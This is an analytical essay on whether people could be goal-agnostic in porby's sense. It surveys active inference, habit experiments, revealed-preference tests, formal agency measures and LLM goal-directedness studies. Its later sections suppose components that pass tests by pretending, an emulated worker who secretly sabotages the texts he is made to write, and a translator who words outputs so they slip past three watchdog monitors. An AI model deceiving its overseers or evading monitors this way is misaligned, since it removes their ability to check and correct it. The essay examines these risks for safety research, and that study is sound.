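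That gives Ilio his strongest case, but it doesn't establish his conclusion. Newborn babies already cry when they are cold or hungry. If Byrnes is right that a learner with no innate drives would act at random forever, the capacity to learn could never have produced a person unless there were some preferences to start from. Ilio's conclusion was also about people, while this version of the argument would at most show that something people develop from is goal-agnostic.

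Ilio's position also has support from outside the thread. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist asks why so many people expect any capable mind to have one final goal that never changes. Nostalgebraist calls such a mind a *wrapper-mind*, because an outer layer holds the goal and uses all the mind's other abilities to pursue it. A wrapper-mind could understand an ethical argument but would never change its goal because of one. People do sometimes change their goals in this way. For example, a barrister who has spent twenty years trying to win cases may start to wonder whether winning them is worth anything, and end up running a school.

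This is a good reason to doubt that each person has a single fixed underlying goal, which would quickly refute Ilio if it existed. But someone without a fixed final goal can still have many smaller preferences that nothing she hears will remove. The barrister may change her ambitions three times and never stop caring whether her son is drowning.

Even if context did set every one of a person's dials, she might not be goal-agnostic, because she might still work hard at whatever goal she currently had. She would have to be more like the predictor, which continues a schemer's speech without any standing wish to help schemers. Most people who take up a cause because their friends did, though, seem to want it to succeed.

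People also fail the condition about dangerous optimizers. A few people have used great ability to try to conquer their neighbours. Most random samples of human behaviour would show somebody asleep, eating or at work, but the chance of sampling a dangerous optimizer is still far too high to be negligible by porby's standard.

### If the brain is a predictor

The best candidates for goal agnosticism are predictors, so it might help Ilio if the brain were a predictor too. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed *active inference*, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either revise it or act to make it come true. A woman who expects warm hands and feels cold ones can conclude that her hands are cold or put on gloves. In this theory, a set point is a prediction that the brain hardly ever revises.

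A simplified version of the mathematics shows how a predictor can turn into a thermostat. Let s be the body temperature that the brain senses, r the temperature that it expects in the long run, and m its current estimate. The brain tries to reduce

F = a(s − m)² + b(m − r)²

where a is how much it trusts the senses and b is how firmly it holds the long-run expectation. For a given reading, the best estimate is an average of the reading and the expectation, weighted by a and b:

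m = (a s + b r)/(a + b)

Putting this back into the first equation gives what remains after the brain has revised its estimate as well as it can:

F = ab/(a + b) × (s − r)²

The remaining F is proportional to the square of a thermostat's error, and the woman can reduce it further only by changing s, by shivering or finding a coat. Suppose her temperature is 35 °C, she expects 37 °C and a is 1. If b is 99, her estimate is 36.98 °C, F is 3.96 and she has a strong reason to warm up. If b is 0, her estimate is 35 °C and F is 0, so she would register that she was cold but do nothing about it.

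Porby's ideal predictor is like the woman with b at 0. It fits its predictions to the evidence and gains nothing by changing the evidence. When b is large, the brain makes its predictions accurate by acting on the world, like the weather forecaster who hires a plane to seed the clouds. Under active inference, people are therefore the kind of predictor that porby wanted to exclude.

A defender of Ilio might say that the expectation varies with the situation. Someone in a sauna expects to be hot, and someone on a diet expects to be hungry. This would make r more like a dial that can be set freely. But the theory needs some expectations that hardly change, because a person who came to expect a body temperature of 25 °C would soon die.

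Critics of the theory have long asked why people don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, if they want to avoid surprises. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. The theory measures surprise as the negative natural logarithm of a state's probability. Suppose a woman expects to spend 1% of her waking hours in dark, silent rooms and 60% in company. Being in such a room then has a surprise of 4.6, and being in company has a surprise of 0.5. She would also get hungry in the room, which is even more surprising for a creature that expects to eat.

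This answers the objection, but it treats everything that motivates people as an expectation. A theorist can then explain any behaviour by saying that the person expected to do it, much as a control theorist can always invent another set point. And if someone keeps expecting food, daylight and company no matter how often she doesn't get them, her expectations function as unconditional preferences.

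Another possibility is that the brain contains a goal-agnostic predictor alongside other systems. Porby's view of characters applies here. Porby said that if an ideal predictor reproduced a particular human's behaviour, the simulated human would still not be goal-agnostic.

### Animals that weigh costs

Someone could also try to rescue Ilio's conclusion by denying that people pursue goals. David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour at Oxford, argued that animals mostly don't. In *Opportunity versus goals in robots, animals and people* (1995), he used "goal-directed" in a strict sense, to mean guided by an explicit representation of the goal. A marble in a bowl reaches the same place every time without representing it, so it isn't goal-directed in his sense. He thought an animal guided this way would tend to keep pursuing its goal even when something else had become more worthwhile. A well-adapted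 animal should instead keep weighing the benefits and drawbacks of everything it could be doing.

Suppose a blackbird is four worms short. Its hunger is the square of the number of worms it lacks, and each trip across the lawn while a cat is watching carries a risk of 4 on the same scale. The first worm reduces its hunger from 16 to 9, a drop of 7, so the trip is worth the risk. The second reduces it by 5, so the bird goes again. The third would reduce it by only 3, so the bird stays in the hedge, still two worms short. If the cat goes indoors, the bird comes out and eats the last two worms.

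The bird in this example follows a rule about costs and doesn't represent being full, or any other goal. An observer who thought its goal was to be full would be puzzled to see it give up halfway.

McFarland thought much the same might be true of people, which is harder to accept. But a person can represent a goal without pursuing it blindly. A man on his way to catch a train can have the station clearly in mind and still turn back when he sees that the road has flooded.

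Even if McFarland is right about people as well as birds, it wouldn't follow that either is goal-agnostic. The blackbird's rule gives every situation a cost based on how hungry the bird is and whether the cat can see it. The negative of that cost is a utility function over states of the world. The bird prefers a worm with no cat to the same worm with a cat, whatever it has just seen or heard, just as the person who dislikes bread prefers the garlic by itself.

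## How goal-directed are people, by the available tests?

Psychologists call behaviour *goal-directed* when it depends on what the agent expects an act to bring about and on how much the agent values that result. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the result's current value. Suppose a blackbird has just been ill from eating a bad worm. If it crosses the lawn because it expects worms and wants them, it should now stay in the hedge. If the sight of wet grass alone sets it hopping, it will probably go out as before.

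The difference matters for Ilio's conclusion because someone who acted only from habit would be little more than a long list of responses to situations. That is close to how porby describes a goal-agnostic system.

### Spoiling the reward

The standard test for telling goal-directed action from habit is *outcome devaluation*, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the pellets less desirable to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it sick after it eats them. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses, but give it no food. As in Balleine and Dickinson's experiments, withholding the food keeps the rat from learning anything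 new by pressing. If it presses less, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the pellets.

Rats with moderate training press less, but those with extensive training keep pressing, so practice seems to have turned a goal-directed act into a habit.

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same result in 31 people, who pressed keys for M&Ms or corn chips on either one day or three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. Those who had pressed on three days were less inclined to stop pressing for the snack they had tired of.

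De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people through practice.

| People | What they worked for | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
| 43 | Coins in a game | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials |
| 64 | M&Ms and corn chips | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses |
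| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses |

In the first experiment, students pressed a foot pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist on the same side. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. On average, responses fell by 74% on that side and by 2% on the other. Longer training made no reliable difference in this experiment or the other four. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most practice adjusted, if anything, better than those with a moderate amount. In the last three experiments, the data were about four times more likely if practice made no difference than if it did.

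The two snack experiments copied Tricomi's procedure. The popcorn experiment ended with an extra test under time pressure. Each picture stayed on screen for 0.8 seconds, and people were told to respond only for the snack they still wanted. They pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times out of 27 for the other.

That looks very goal-directed, but the experiments made it fairly easy. The experimenters repeated every day that nobody had to press for food they didn't want. Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day, and they lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think about what they were doing. Three days is also a short time to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which it took people 66 days on average, and some of them 254. In all five experiments, people still responded to some extent for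 things they no longer valued, especially in the two with snacks.

Later researchers had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they got more practice and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a session of only about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants from one version and about 30% from another, and they had not yet compared the results with people's habits in daily life.

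So people can form habits in the laboratory, though apparently less readily than rats. They can also form something like a habit on purpose. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* reports that Verhoeven and colleagues found that people made fewer slips with a plan such as "if I see this picture, I will press that key" than with a reminder of which outcome to avoid. Like a habit, the plan links a situation to a response, but the person adopts it to serve a goal. However, a planning technique had no effect in the coin experiment, and similar plans failed to break smoking habits in another study.

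A high score on these tests doesn't show that someone has unconditional preferences. When a woman stops pressing for M&Ms after eating a large bowl of them, it is because her liking for them depends on how full she is, and the test relies on that dependence. The students with the pedals are a better case for porby, because they disliked shocks throughout and stopped pressing only the pedal that no longer prevented one.

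### Using a map

Devaluation tests have another weakness, which de Wit and colleagues acknowledge. They measure habits and goal-directed control as opposites, so a person who keeps pressing may have strong habits or just weak goal-directed control. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to keep pressing, for example, and some evidence suggests that they do so because their goal-directed control is weak.

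In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the *two-step task*, which many researchers hoped would measure the two separately. It works like a game with a red boat and a blue boat. The red boat usually sails to the north island and the blue one to the south island, but sometimes the wind sends a boat to the other island. On each island the player opens a chest that may contain a coin, and the chances of finding one change slowly over time.

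Suppose a player takes the red boat, gets blown to the south island and finds a coin. If she just repeats choices that led to a coin, she will take the red boat again. If she uses what she knows about where the boats go, she will take the blue boat, because it usually goes south.

| Where the boat went | Coin? | Player who repeats what paid | Player with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual island | Yes | Same boat | Same boat |
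| Wrong island | Yes | Same boat | Other boat |
| Usual island | No | Other boat | Other boat |
| Wrong island | No | Other boat | Same boat |

Researchers call the first strategy *model-free* and the second *model-based*. Daw and colleagues found signs of both in people's choices.

The model-free part hasn't worked well as a measure of habit. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies in which people who used the map more also adjusted better to devaluation, while the model-free part was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In the mobile game study, model-free learning was even associated with goal-directed behaviour, and use of the map was associated with neither goal-directed behaviour nor habit, although that analysis was exploratory. Still, the task seems to show that people often choose by working out where an act will lead, which is one of the two requirements for goal-directed behaviour.

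### Consistent choices

Economists usually ask instead whether a person's choices are consistent enough for one utility function to describe them. They call this a test of *revealed preference* because it uses only what people choose.

Suppose a woman has £10 to spend on fruit in each of two weeks. In the first week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. In the second week the prices are the other way round, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each basket costs £10. But in either week the other basket would have cost only £8:

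- First week: 4 × £1 + 2 × £2 = £8
- Second week: 2 × £2 + 4 × £1 = £8

In the first week she could have bought the second basket and had £2 left over, but she chose the first, so she seems to prefer it. Her choice in the second week suggests that she prefers the second. No utility function that rises with the amount of each fruit can describe both choices.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed a way to measure how bad such a contradiction is. His method reduces every budget to the same fraction of its original size, and the largest fraction at which the contradiction disappears is the *efficiency index*. At 80% of her budget, the woman has £8, just enough for the other basket, so she could be indifferent between the two. Above 80% the contradiction returns, so her index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1.

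Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published a large study of this kind in 2014, using a panel of Dutch households. Participants repeatedly divided a budget between two accounts at prices that changed each time, knowing that chance would decide which account paid out. Most chose fairly consistently, but the degree of consistency varied widely. More consistent people tended to have more education, higher incomes and greater wealth.

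An index near 1 is weak evidence that a person is pursuing a goal. If the prices had stayed the same and only the budget had grown, almost any purchases that used up the money would have passed. A rule such as "spend half the money on each fruit" passes at any prices, so a machine following that rule could score a perfect 1 without wanting fruit.

The woman's low score may not count against her either. Both baskets might have been sensible if her mother, who loves apples, came to stay in the second week. The test assumes that her preferences stayed the same and varies only prices and budgets. Someone who did all her shopping for her mother could be perfectly consistent, but her choices would reflect her mother's tastes and would change if she shopped for somebody else. A language model playing a fussy shopper could pass in the same way. A researcher looking for a preference that holds in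 every context would have to change the context as well as the prices.

### Agent or device?

Computer scientists have tried to define agency so that the same test can apply to a person, an animal or a machine. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's idea that observers treat something as an agent when that helps them predict it. They compare two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* does whatever best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

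probability of an agent = A/(A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent explanations give to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device explanations give to it.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the agent explanations, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. In the device explanations, each move depended on what was in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanations were favoured by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanations were strongly favoured. The triangle counted as an agent even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was hard to explain any other way.

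In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. An observer who assumed it had a single goal would have called it a device, but one who allowed for occasional changes of goal would have been almost certain it was an agent. An observer would have to make the same allowance for the barrister who gave up winning cases to run a school.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the "knife edge" because the descriptions of its rule and its goal are about equally short. For a person, the description of the goal is usually far shorter. If we know a woman is trying to catch the 8:15, we can predict that she will run, cut through the car park and get annoyed at a red light. A rule that produced all this from what she saw and heard would be extremely long.

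This makes a person look like an agent, but it doesn't distinguish her from a predictor. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that picks moves without looking ahead. It only reacts to the board, yet the simplest description of it is that it wants to win. The verdict also depends on which goals the observer considers. A triangle whose goal was to sit in a particular corner might have passed for a device, because the list of goals included only balloons.

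### If actions had other effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that something can pass a test of actual behaviour by luck, as a rock might if it happened to be the perfect size to block a pipe. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

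Their example is a mouse on ice with cheese on one side of it. Three times out of four it goes where it means to, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that it slips the wrong way three times out of four. The chances swap over, and a mouse that learns of this should start heading left to end up on the right. If it does, it was moving for the sake of the cheese.

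A plain thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, it will still turn the device on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, most programs trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training ends, though the training process is one.

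People pass these tests more clearly than anything else. A man whose hotel shower has its taps the wrong way round will learn to use them correctly after a scalding or two, or straight away if someone warns him. Some of his body's responses are less adaptable, and he would presumably go on shivering even if it made him colder.

The man in the shower therefore has something that a plain thermostat lacks, but it could still consist only of controllers. A thermostat that could reorganise itself as Powers describes would eventually find the right connection by chance and start passing the test. Ilio could still be right about where volitions come from if the controllers can learn.

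### Scoring a thermostat

Both of these tests either classify a system or give the odds that it belongs to a class. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how goal-directed a system is toward a particular result. Their measure is how much better an observer can predict the system by assuming that it pursues that result than by guessing at random.

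Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes toward it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes a slightly clumsy cheese-seeker can match this exactly. The average logarithm of the probability he gives to the mouse's actual moves is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guesses would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese, or always ran away from it, would score 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on the score of the mouse that runs away.

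The same calculation applies to the dispute about dials. Suppose a unit's dial is taped at 22 °C, and the room is too cold or too warm equally often. The unit always chooses correctly between heating and cooling, so its score for the room's temperature is 0.69. Now suppose someone removes the tape and tosses a coin to set the dial at 15 °C or 25 °C, while the room starts at 20 °C. The unit cools half the time and heats half the time, so an observer who considers only the temperature can predict its choice no better than chance, and the score is 0. If the observer also considers the dial, and assumes that the unit's goal is to make the temperature match it, the score returns to 0.69.

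The fall to 0 is consistent with porby's view that a thermostat with a free dial has no fixed preference about temperature. The return to 0.69 supports the critic who thought it had a preference for matching the dial. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that the goal-directedness of systems that take instructions shows up fully only when the goal includes the instruction.

In principle, a researcher could do the same for a person. They could score a mother's choices for her children's safety, first ignoring where she was and what anyone had told her, and then taking both into account. If the first score were almost as high as the second, that would be good evidence for the sort of preference porby has in mind.

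This would be very difficult in practice because nobody can calculate the score just by watching. It requires trying out other ways of behaving in the same surroundings, and a mother can't relive last year with different choices. Raw scores also grow with the number of decisions. A thermostat that made 100 perfect on-off choices would score about 69, while a person who made ten perfect choices, each among four options, would score about 14.

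The measure doesn't separate ends from means either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a woman's work affects her son's medical treatment only through the money it brings in, she must appear at least as goal-directed toward the money as toward the treatment. Easy goals also tend to produce low scores, so a person breathing normally on dry land would show little sign of wanting air. In one of the team's simulations, a perfect policy's score dropped from 37.8 to 16.8 as the target grew from one square to three, because doing well became easier.

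### Language models on similar tests

A language model may fail a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two causes by first testing a model's abilities on smaller subtasks. For example, a model that measures blocks accurately when asked to might take only one careless measurement when it has to build the tallest tower it can, and so fail to use an ability it has. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed, especially when a task required gathering information. Newer models have since replaced those, so the result may not describe current ones.

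In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model. They gave the model a map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model did worse in larger and more cluttered mazes, but no worse when they rotated or reflected a maze. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

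Then they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward it. In mazes with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the key about two thirds of the time.

The model's attraction to the key resembles the behaviour of the people who kept pressing for a snack they no longer wanted, but the results aren't comparable. The people had practised pressing for the snack and then lost their appetite for it. The researchers never trained the model to value the key, and it was probably drawn to the key because keys in games are usually useful. To compare the model with people, researchers would have to put people through the same mazes.

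Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model was and where the goal lay. The model's moves mostly fitted that map. The map helps to interpret behaviour that is ambiguous on its own, since a model that heads straight to the wrong square may be pursuing the right goal with a wrong estimate of its position.

### Goals and mistakes

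De Wit and colleagues mention a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. The habit made no such difference in a meeting room. Most people would conclude that the cinema-goers wanted to enjoy their food and that habit overrode that wish, but perhaps they wanted to chew something during a film, whatever it tasted like, and did what they wanted.

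Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that this sort of doubt is quite general. To infer a person's goals, an observer also needs to know how well she pursues them, and the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. She may be pursuing a goal with some mistakes, or perfectly pursuing the odd goal of doing exactly what she does. She may even want the opposite of what she seems to want, and choose the worst option every time.

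It seems as if simplicity should rule out the silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. Anyone who knows a person's true goals and how she pursues them can work out her behaviour, so a description of the behaviour need not be much longer than a description of both. And adding "and this is precisely what she wants" to a description of her behaviour hardly lengthens it. So if L stands for the length of the shortest description,

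L(silly explanation) ≤ L(behaviour) + a little ≤ L(true explanation) + a little more

The silly explanation is therefore never much longer than the true one, and may be shorter.

Running more experiments doesn't by itself remove the problem. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that experimenters can identify an agent's goal if they can design its surroundings as they like. But the proof assumes that the agent pursues its goal perfectly, which is what is in doubt with people.

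Researchers get around this by adding assumptions about people that don't come from the choices under study. De Wit and colleagues asked participants how much they wanted each snack and took the answers as a guide to what the participants valued. This is reasonable, and people do much the same with friends. But someone who didn't already share those assumptions couldn't have learned them from the key presses.

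The same difficulty affects the definition of goal agnosticism, for people as well as for assistants that users can trick. If the man who has decided to stop looking at his phone still picks it up when he is bored, he may have an unconditional preference not to look at it and sometimes fail to act on it, or he may have a preference that never covered times when he is bored. A record of when he picks up the phone would be the same in both cases.

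## Could a person be used as a subprogram?

Researchers may never find a sure way to read a person's goals from her behaviour, but the people who depend on her rarely need one. A court, for example, can use an interpreter without knowing what she wants. In the thread under the *FAQ*, Ilio suggested using a person as a subprogram. He based the suggestion on two stranger cases, both thought experiments about people under extreme outside control.

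### Choosing the right clone

One case involves porby's billions of clones, raised in different ways until someone is satisfied with the results. When porby replied that the clones' preferences count regardless of how they arose, Ilio explained that he had meant someone who selects for goal agnosticism itself.

He had made a similar point about dogs. Breeders decide which traits to pass on, and can be fairly confident they won't produce a paperclip maximiser by accident. Porby agreed that dogs probably aren't paperclip maximisers, but said they still seem to have preferences about the world. A farmer who wants a good sheepdog picks a puppy that is keen on herding. Someone choosing among clones for a job would probably do the same, and end up with a clone whose preferences suited the job.

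Ilio also asked how anyone could tell an agent that is goal-agnostic from one that only wants to be. Both do nothing until asked, and then do what was asked. Porby answered that if the agent behaves in a goal-agnostic way in all circumstances, it is goal-agnostic, and the wanting is an "implementation detail". If it doesn't, its instrumental behaviour should eventually show that it isn't goal-agnostic.

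The selector can't observe a clone in all circumstances, though. Suppose one clone in a million really has no unconditional preferences about the world, and one in ten thousand of the others can hide theirs during the tests. Among two billion clones, 2,000 pass honestly and about 200,000 pass by pretending, so about 99% of the clones that pass are pretending. The selector needs a better test rather than more clones, because adding clones increases both groups at the same rate.

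### The boss with a restart button

In Ilio's other case, porby is a digital brain in a simulated world. An unpleasant boss stops the simulation and restarts it at random whenever porby's preferences prevail over the boss's. Ilio asked whether this would make the simulated porby goal-agnostic.

Porby said no, because the person would still have preferences and a boss would only be overriding them. Treating the boss and the brain as one system doesn't change this, since that system expresses porby's preferences "filtered by my boss's preferences".

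For example, suppose the boss wants a cigarette advertisement and runs an *emulation* of Tomas, a copywriter who hates smoking. An emulation is a simulation of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. In most runs Tomas refuses, and the boss restarts him. In some runs he happens to give in and writes the advertisement, but he may well leave out the claims he finds most dishonest.

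He might also appear to comply while spoiling the work. Let p be the share of runs in which he complies, and let m be the share of the other runs in which he sabotages the text without the boss noticing. The boss keeps everything that looks acceptable, so the spoiled share of what he keeps is

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

If m is 1%, the results are as follows.

| Runs in which Tomas complies | Runs needed per accepted text | Accepted texts that he has spoiled |
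|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

Restarting works well if Tomas hardly minds the job. If he hates it, the boss mostly selects for runs in which Tomas has deceived him.

### What a certificate would have to say

A useful certificate would state what the component does, for which inputs, for how long, and how often it fails. For example, it might state that after a night's sleep, a particular translator can translate Polish commercial contracts into English for up to two hours, with a serious mistake on fewer than one page in 1,000.

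If her true rate were one page in 1,000, her chance of translating n pages without a serious mistake would be

0.999ⁿ

For 3,000 pages this is about 5%. So if she gets through 3,000 pages without one, her rate is probably below the stated limit.

Restarts would make this kind of testing much easier, which may be what Ilio had in mind. A living translator would need months to translate the pages, and she would improve, get bored and perhaps fall ill in that time. An emulation could start every page from the same rested state, with no memory of the earlier pages. But restarting her only makes her behaviour repeatable, and she would still start every run with the same preferences.

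The test pages also have to resemble the pages she will translate later. If a later page reveals that a company is about to evict her sister, her record on ordinary contracts is little help in predicting what she will do. Her employer could exclude such pages from the certificate, but he would have to recognise them before she did.

Certifying a person as goal-agnostic would be far harder. Porby's definition allows only a negligible chance of a dangerous optimizer, and testing alone would need about 3 × 10³⁰ runs without a failure to support an upper limit of one in 10³⁰ on that chance. Porby's case for predictors rests on how training shapes them, and nobody has a comparable argument for people.

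Whether a component has preferences also affects how well safety checks work. The *FAQ* suggests having several independent watchdogs read a system's outputs and halt it if any raises an alarm. If each of three watchdogs misses a tenth of the dangerous outputs, and they miss them independently, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. Porby thinks such simple safeguards have a chance with a goal-agnostic system because it isn't trying to defeat them. But the translator who wanted to protect her sister might find a wording that fooled all three, and then their misses would not be independent.

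### Hugh and his copies

Some proposals in AI safety treat people as callable components quite literally. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* writes H for a human worker who has 15 minutes to do a short task. An algorithm, f(x, n), has to solve a task x while calling the worker at most n times. The simplest algorithm passes the whole task to one worker and returns the answer:

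f(x, n) = H(x)

This works only for problems a person can solve in 15 minutes, so the next idea is to spread the work over a sequence of short tasks.

*Humans Consulting HCH*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), describes a more ambitious arrangement. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The arrangement is called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano presented it as the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

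If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody ever does any work. A commenter called Vaniver explained how Hugh could avoid this. If Hugh can't prove a conjecture, he might see that three smaller results would let him prove it, and ask the machine for each one. Three copies of Hugh then work on those results, splitting them again if necessary, until the pieces are small enough to prove directly. A copy that gets stuck can report that it made no progress.

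Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what this could achieve with ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask. The total is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 days of work

or about three million years, in which nobody remembers more than a single day. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, if the copies had a convenient way to refer to one another's work. He added that most people weren't so optimistic. Cousin_it pointed out that one day isn't even long enough to become fluent in calculus.

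HCH relies on Hugh's judgement and good intentions, so it would make little sense with a Hugh who had no preferences. Christiano hopes the result will reflect Hugh's values, at least when Hugh is prudent and wise. He also thinks a more guarded Hugh may make the whole system less capable but more likely to serve Hugh's interests.

Tiredness matters little, since each copy of Hugh stops after a day and, as another commenter noted, the scheme freezes him while he waits for answers. There is nothing to hide from him, because he has to know about the arrangement to use it. Refusal would be a bigger problem, because if Hugh won't work on a certain kind of question, neither will the other billion Hughs, and the system contains no one else.

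A copy can also manipulate the copies above it through its answers. Cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. HCH requires only that the machine return the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. A machine that always returned the brainwashing text would satisfy this, because Hugh would read the text and return it too. Christiano accepted that the definition allows more than one solution, and that ruling out a bad one would take extra work. A certificate for Hugh would therefore have to cover anything another Hugh might write to him.

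### Workers who last an afternoon

The economist Robin Hanson has tried to predict what would happen if emulations, which he calls *ems*, were cheap. He expects them to do nearly all the work. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he estimated that a typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human, and that the economy would double about every month instead of every 15 years. In that month an em would experience roughly a century, after which it would need to retire.

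At that speed an eight-hour shift takes 29 seconds. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes *spurs*, copies that do one short task and then end or retire. Each starts rested and focused, so tiredness is no more of a problem than it is for Hugh.

Employers in this economy would rely on ems wanting to work, and would make many copies of the most productive and willing people. If one em refused a job, they could copy another. Hanson doesn't expect employers to keep the arrangement secret, and suggests that ems might come to see the end of a spur as something like forgetting an afternoon. That may be easier for the original to accept when agreeing to make the copy than for the copy when it has to stop.

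The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, describes a certified component more fully than Ilio does. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first working copy of a human brain, Miguel Acevedo's. Users value the copy because it starts up cheerful and willing, while most other copies panic and have to go through procedures that secure their cooperation. The good mood of Acevedo's copy depends on its not knowing what is about to happen to it. Heavy work damages its mind, but users can always start again from the original scan.

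The moral objection came up in Ilio's own discussion, where he said he wasn't campaigning for his idea of a curious AI because he disliked any solution that didn't also take care of the AI's well-being. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Tomas can't resign, as a court interpreter could, and his boss reduces the risk to himself by restarting him if he objects. If emulations can suffer, the boss may be seriously wronging Tomas thousands of times a day.

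### Lending out part of oneself

People can let someone else use parts of their minds without any emulation. In *Decomposing Agency*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) lists four things an agent needs. To make tea, a woman needs a goal (a cup of tea), the ability to act (hands and legs), an awareness of her situation (knowing where the kettle is) and the ability to plan (working out that she'll go downstairs and put it on). One person usually has all four, but different people can supply them.

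A coach may supply only the planning, working from the client's goals and description of the situation. A management consultant may also supply an understanding of the situation. A web designer plans and carries out the work, though her client may never tell her why he wants the site. A doctor who follows the wishes of a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals.

This is probably the best version of Ilio's idea. The coach has goals of his own, but doing his job well often means setting them aside. *Decomposing Agency* notes that people can plan for goals they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. A commenter on the post adds that people absorbed in a task mostly don't ask whether they should be doing something else.

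The risk is an ulterior motive. For example, a consultant who wants to be hired again may recommend a plan that needs more consulting. The post treats this as more serious than a fixed limit, such as a friend's unwillingness to suggest anything illegal. A certificate could mention the friend's limit in one line, but the consultant's motive could affect any plan he makes, and he might not be aware of it.

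People also set their goals aside only temporarily. The web designer may go all afternoon without thinking about her children, but if their school calls to say that one of them is hurt, she will leave. Her preference for their safety never went away, and her client can rely on her for the afternoon because such calls are rare.

### A predictor of one person

On Porby's account, a perfect predictor of the designer would reproduce her preferences as well as her skill. The *FAQ* considers a predictor trained to predict perfectly what one particular human would do in all conditions, and Porby says it would not be goal-agnostic. The human's preferences about the world hold across those conditions, so the best description of the predictor's behaviour includes them, and running it will have the consequences one would expect from that human.

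Porby compares this with a milder case, in which developers train a new predictor on the chess moves of an old one. If the training data also include a huge range of other inputs with sensible continuations, the new predictor can still be goal-agnostic, because strong chess is only one of the many things it does. Training on nothing but chess leaves much more room for unconditional preferences, though porby still expects the predictor to imitate good play rather than pursue winning above all else. A predictor of one person is a more extreme case because its training data contain nobody who wants anything different.

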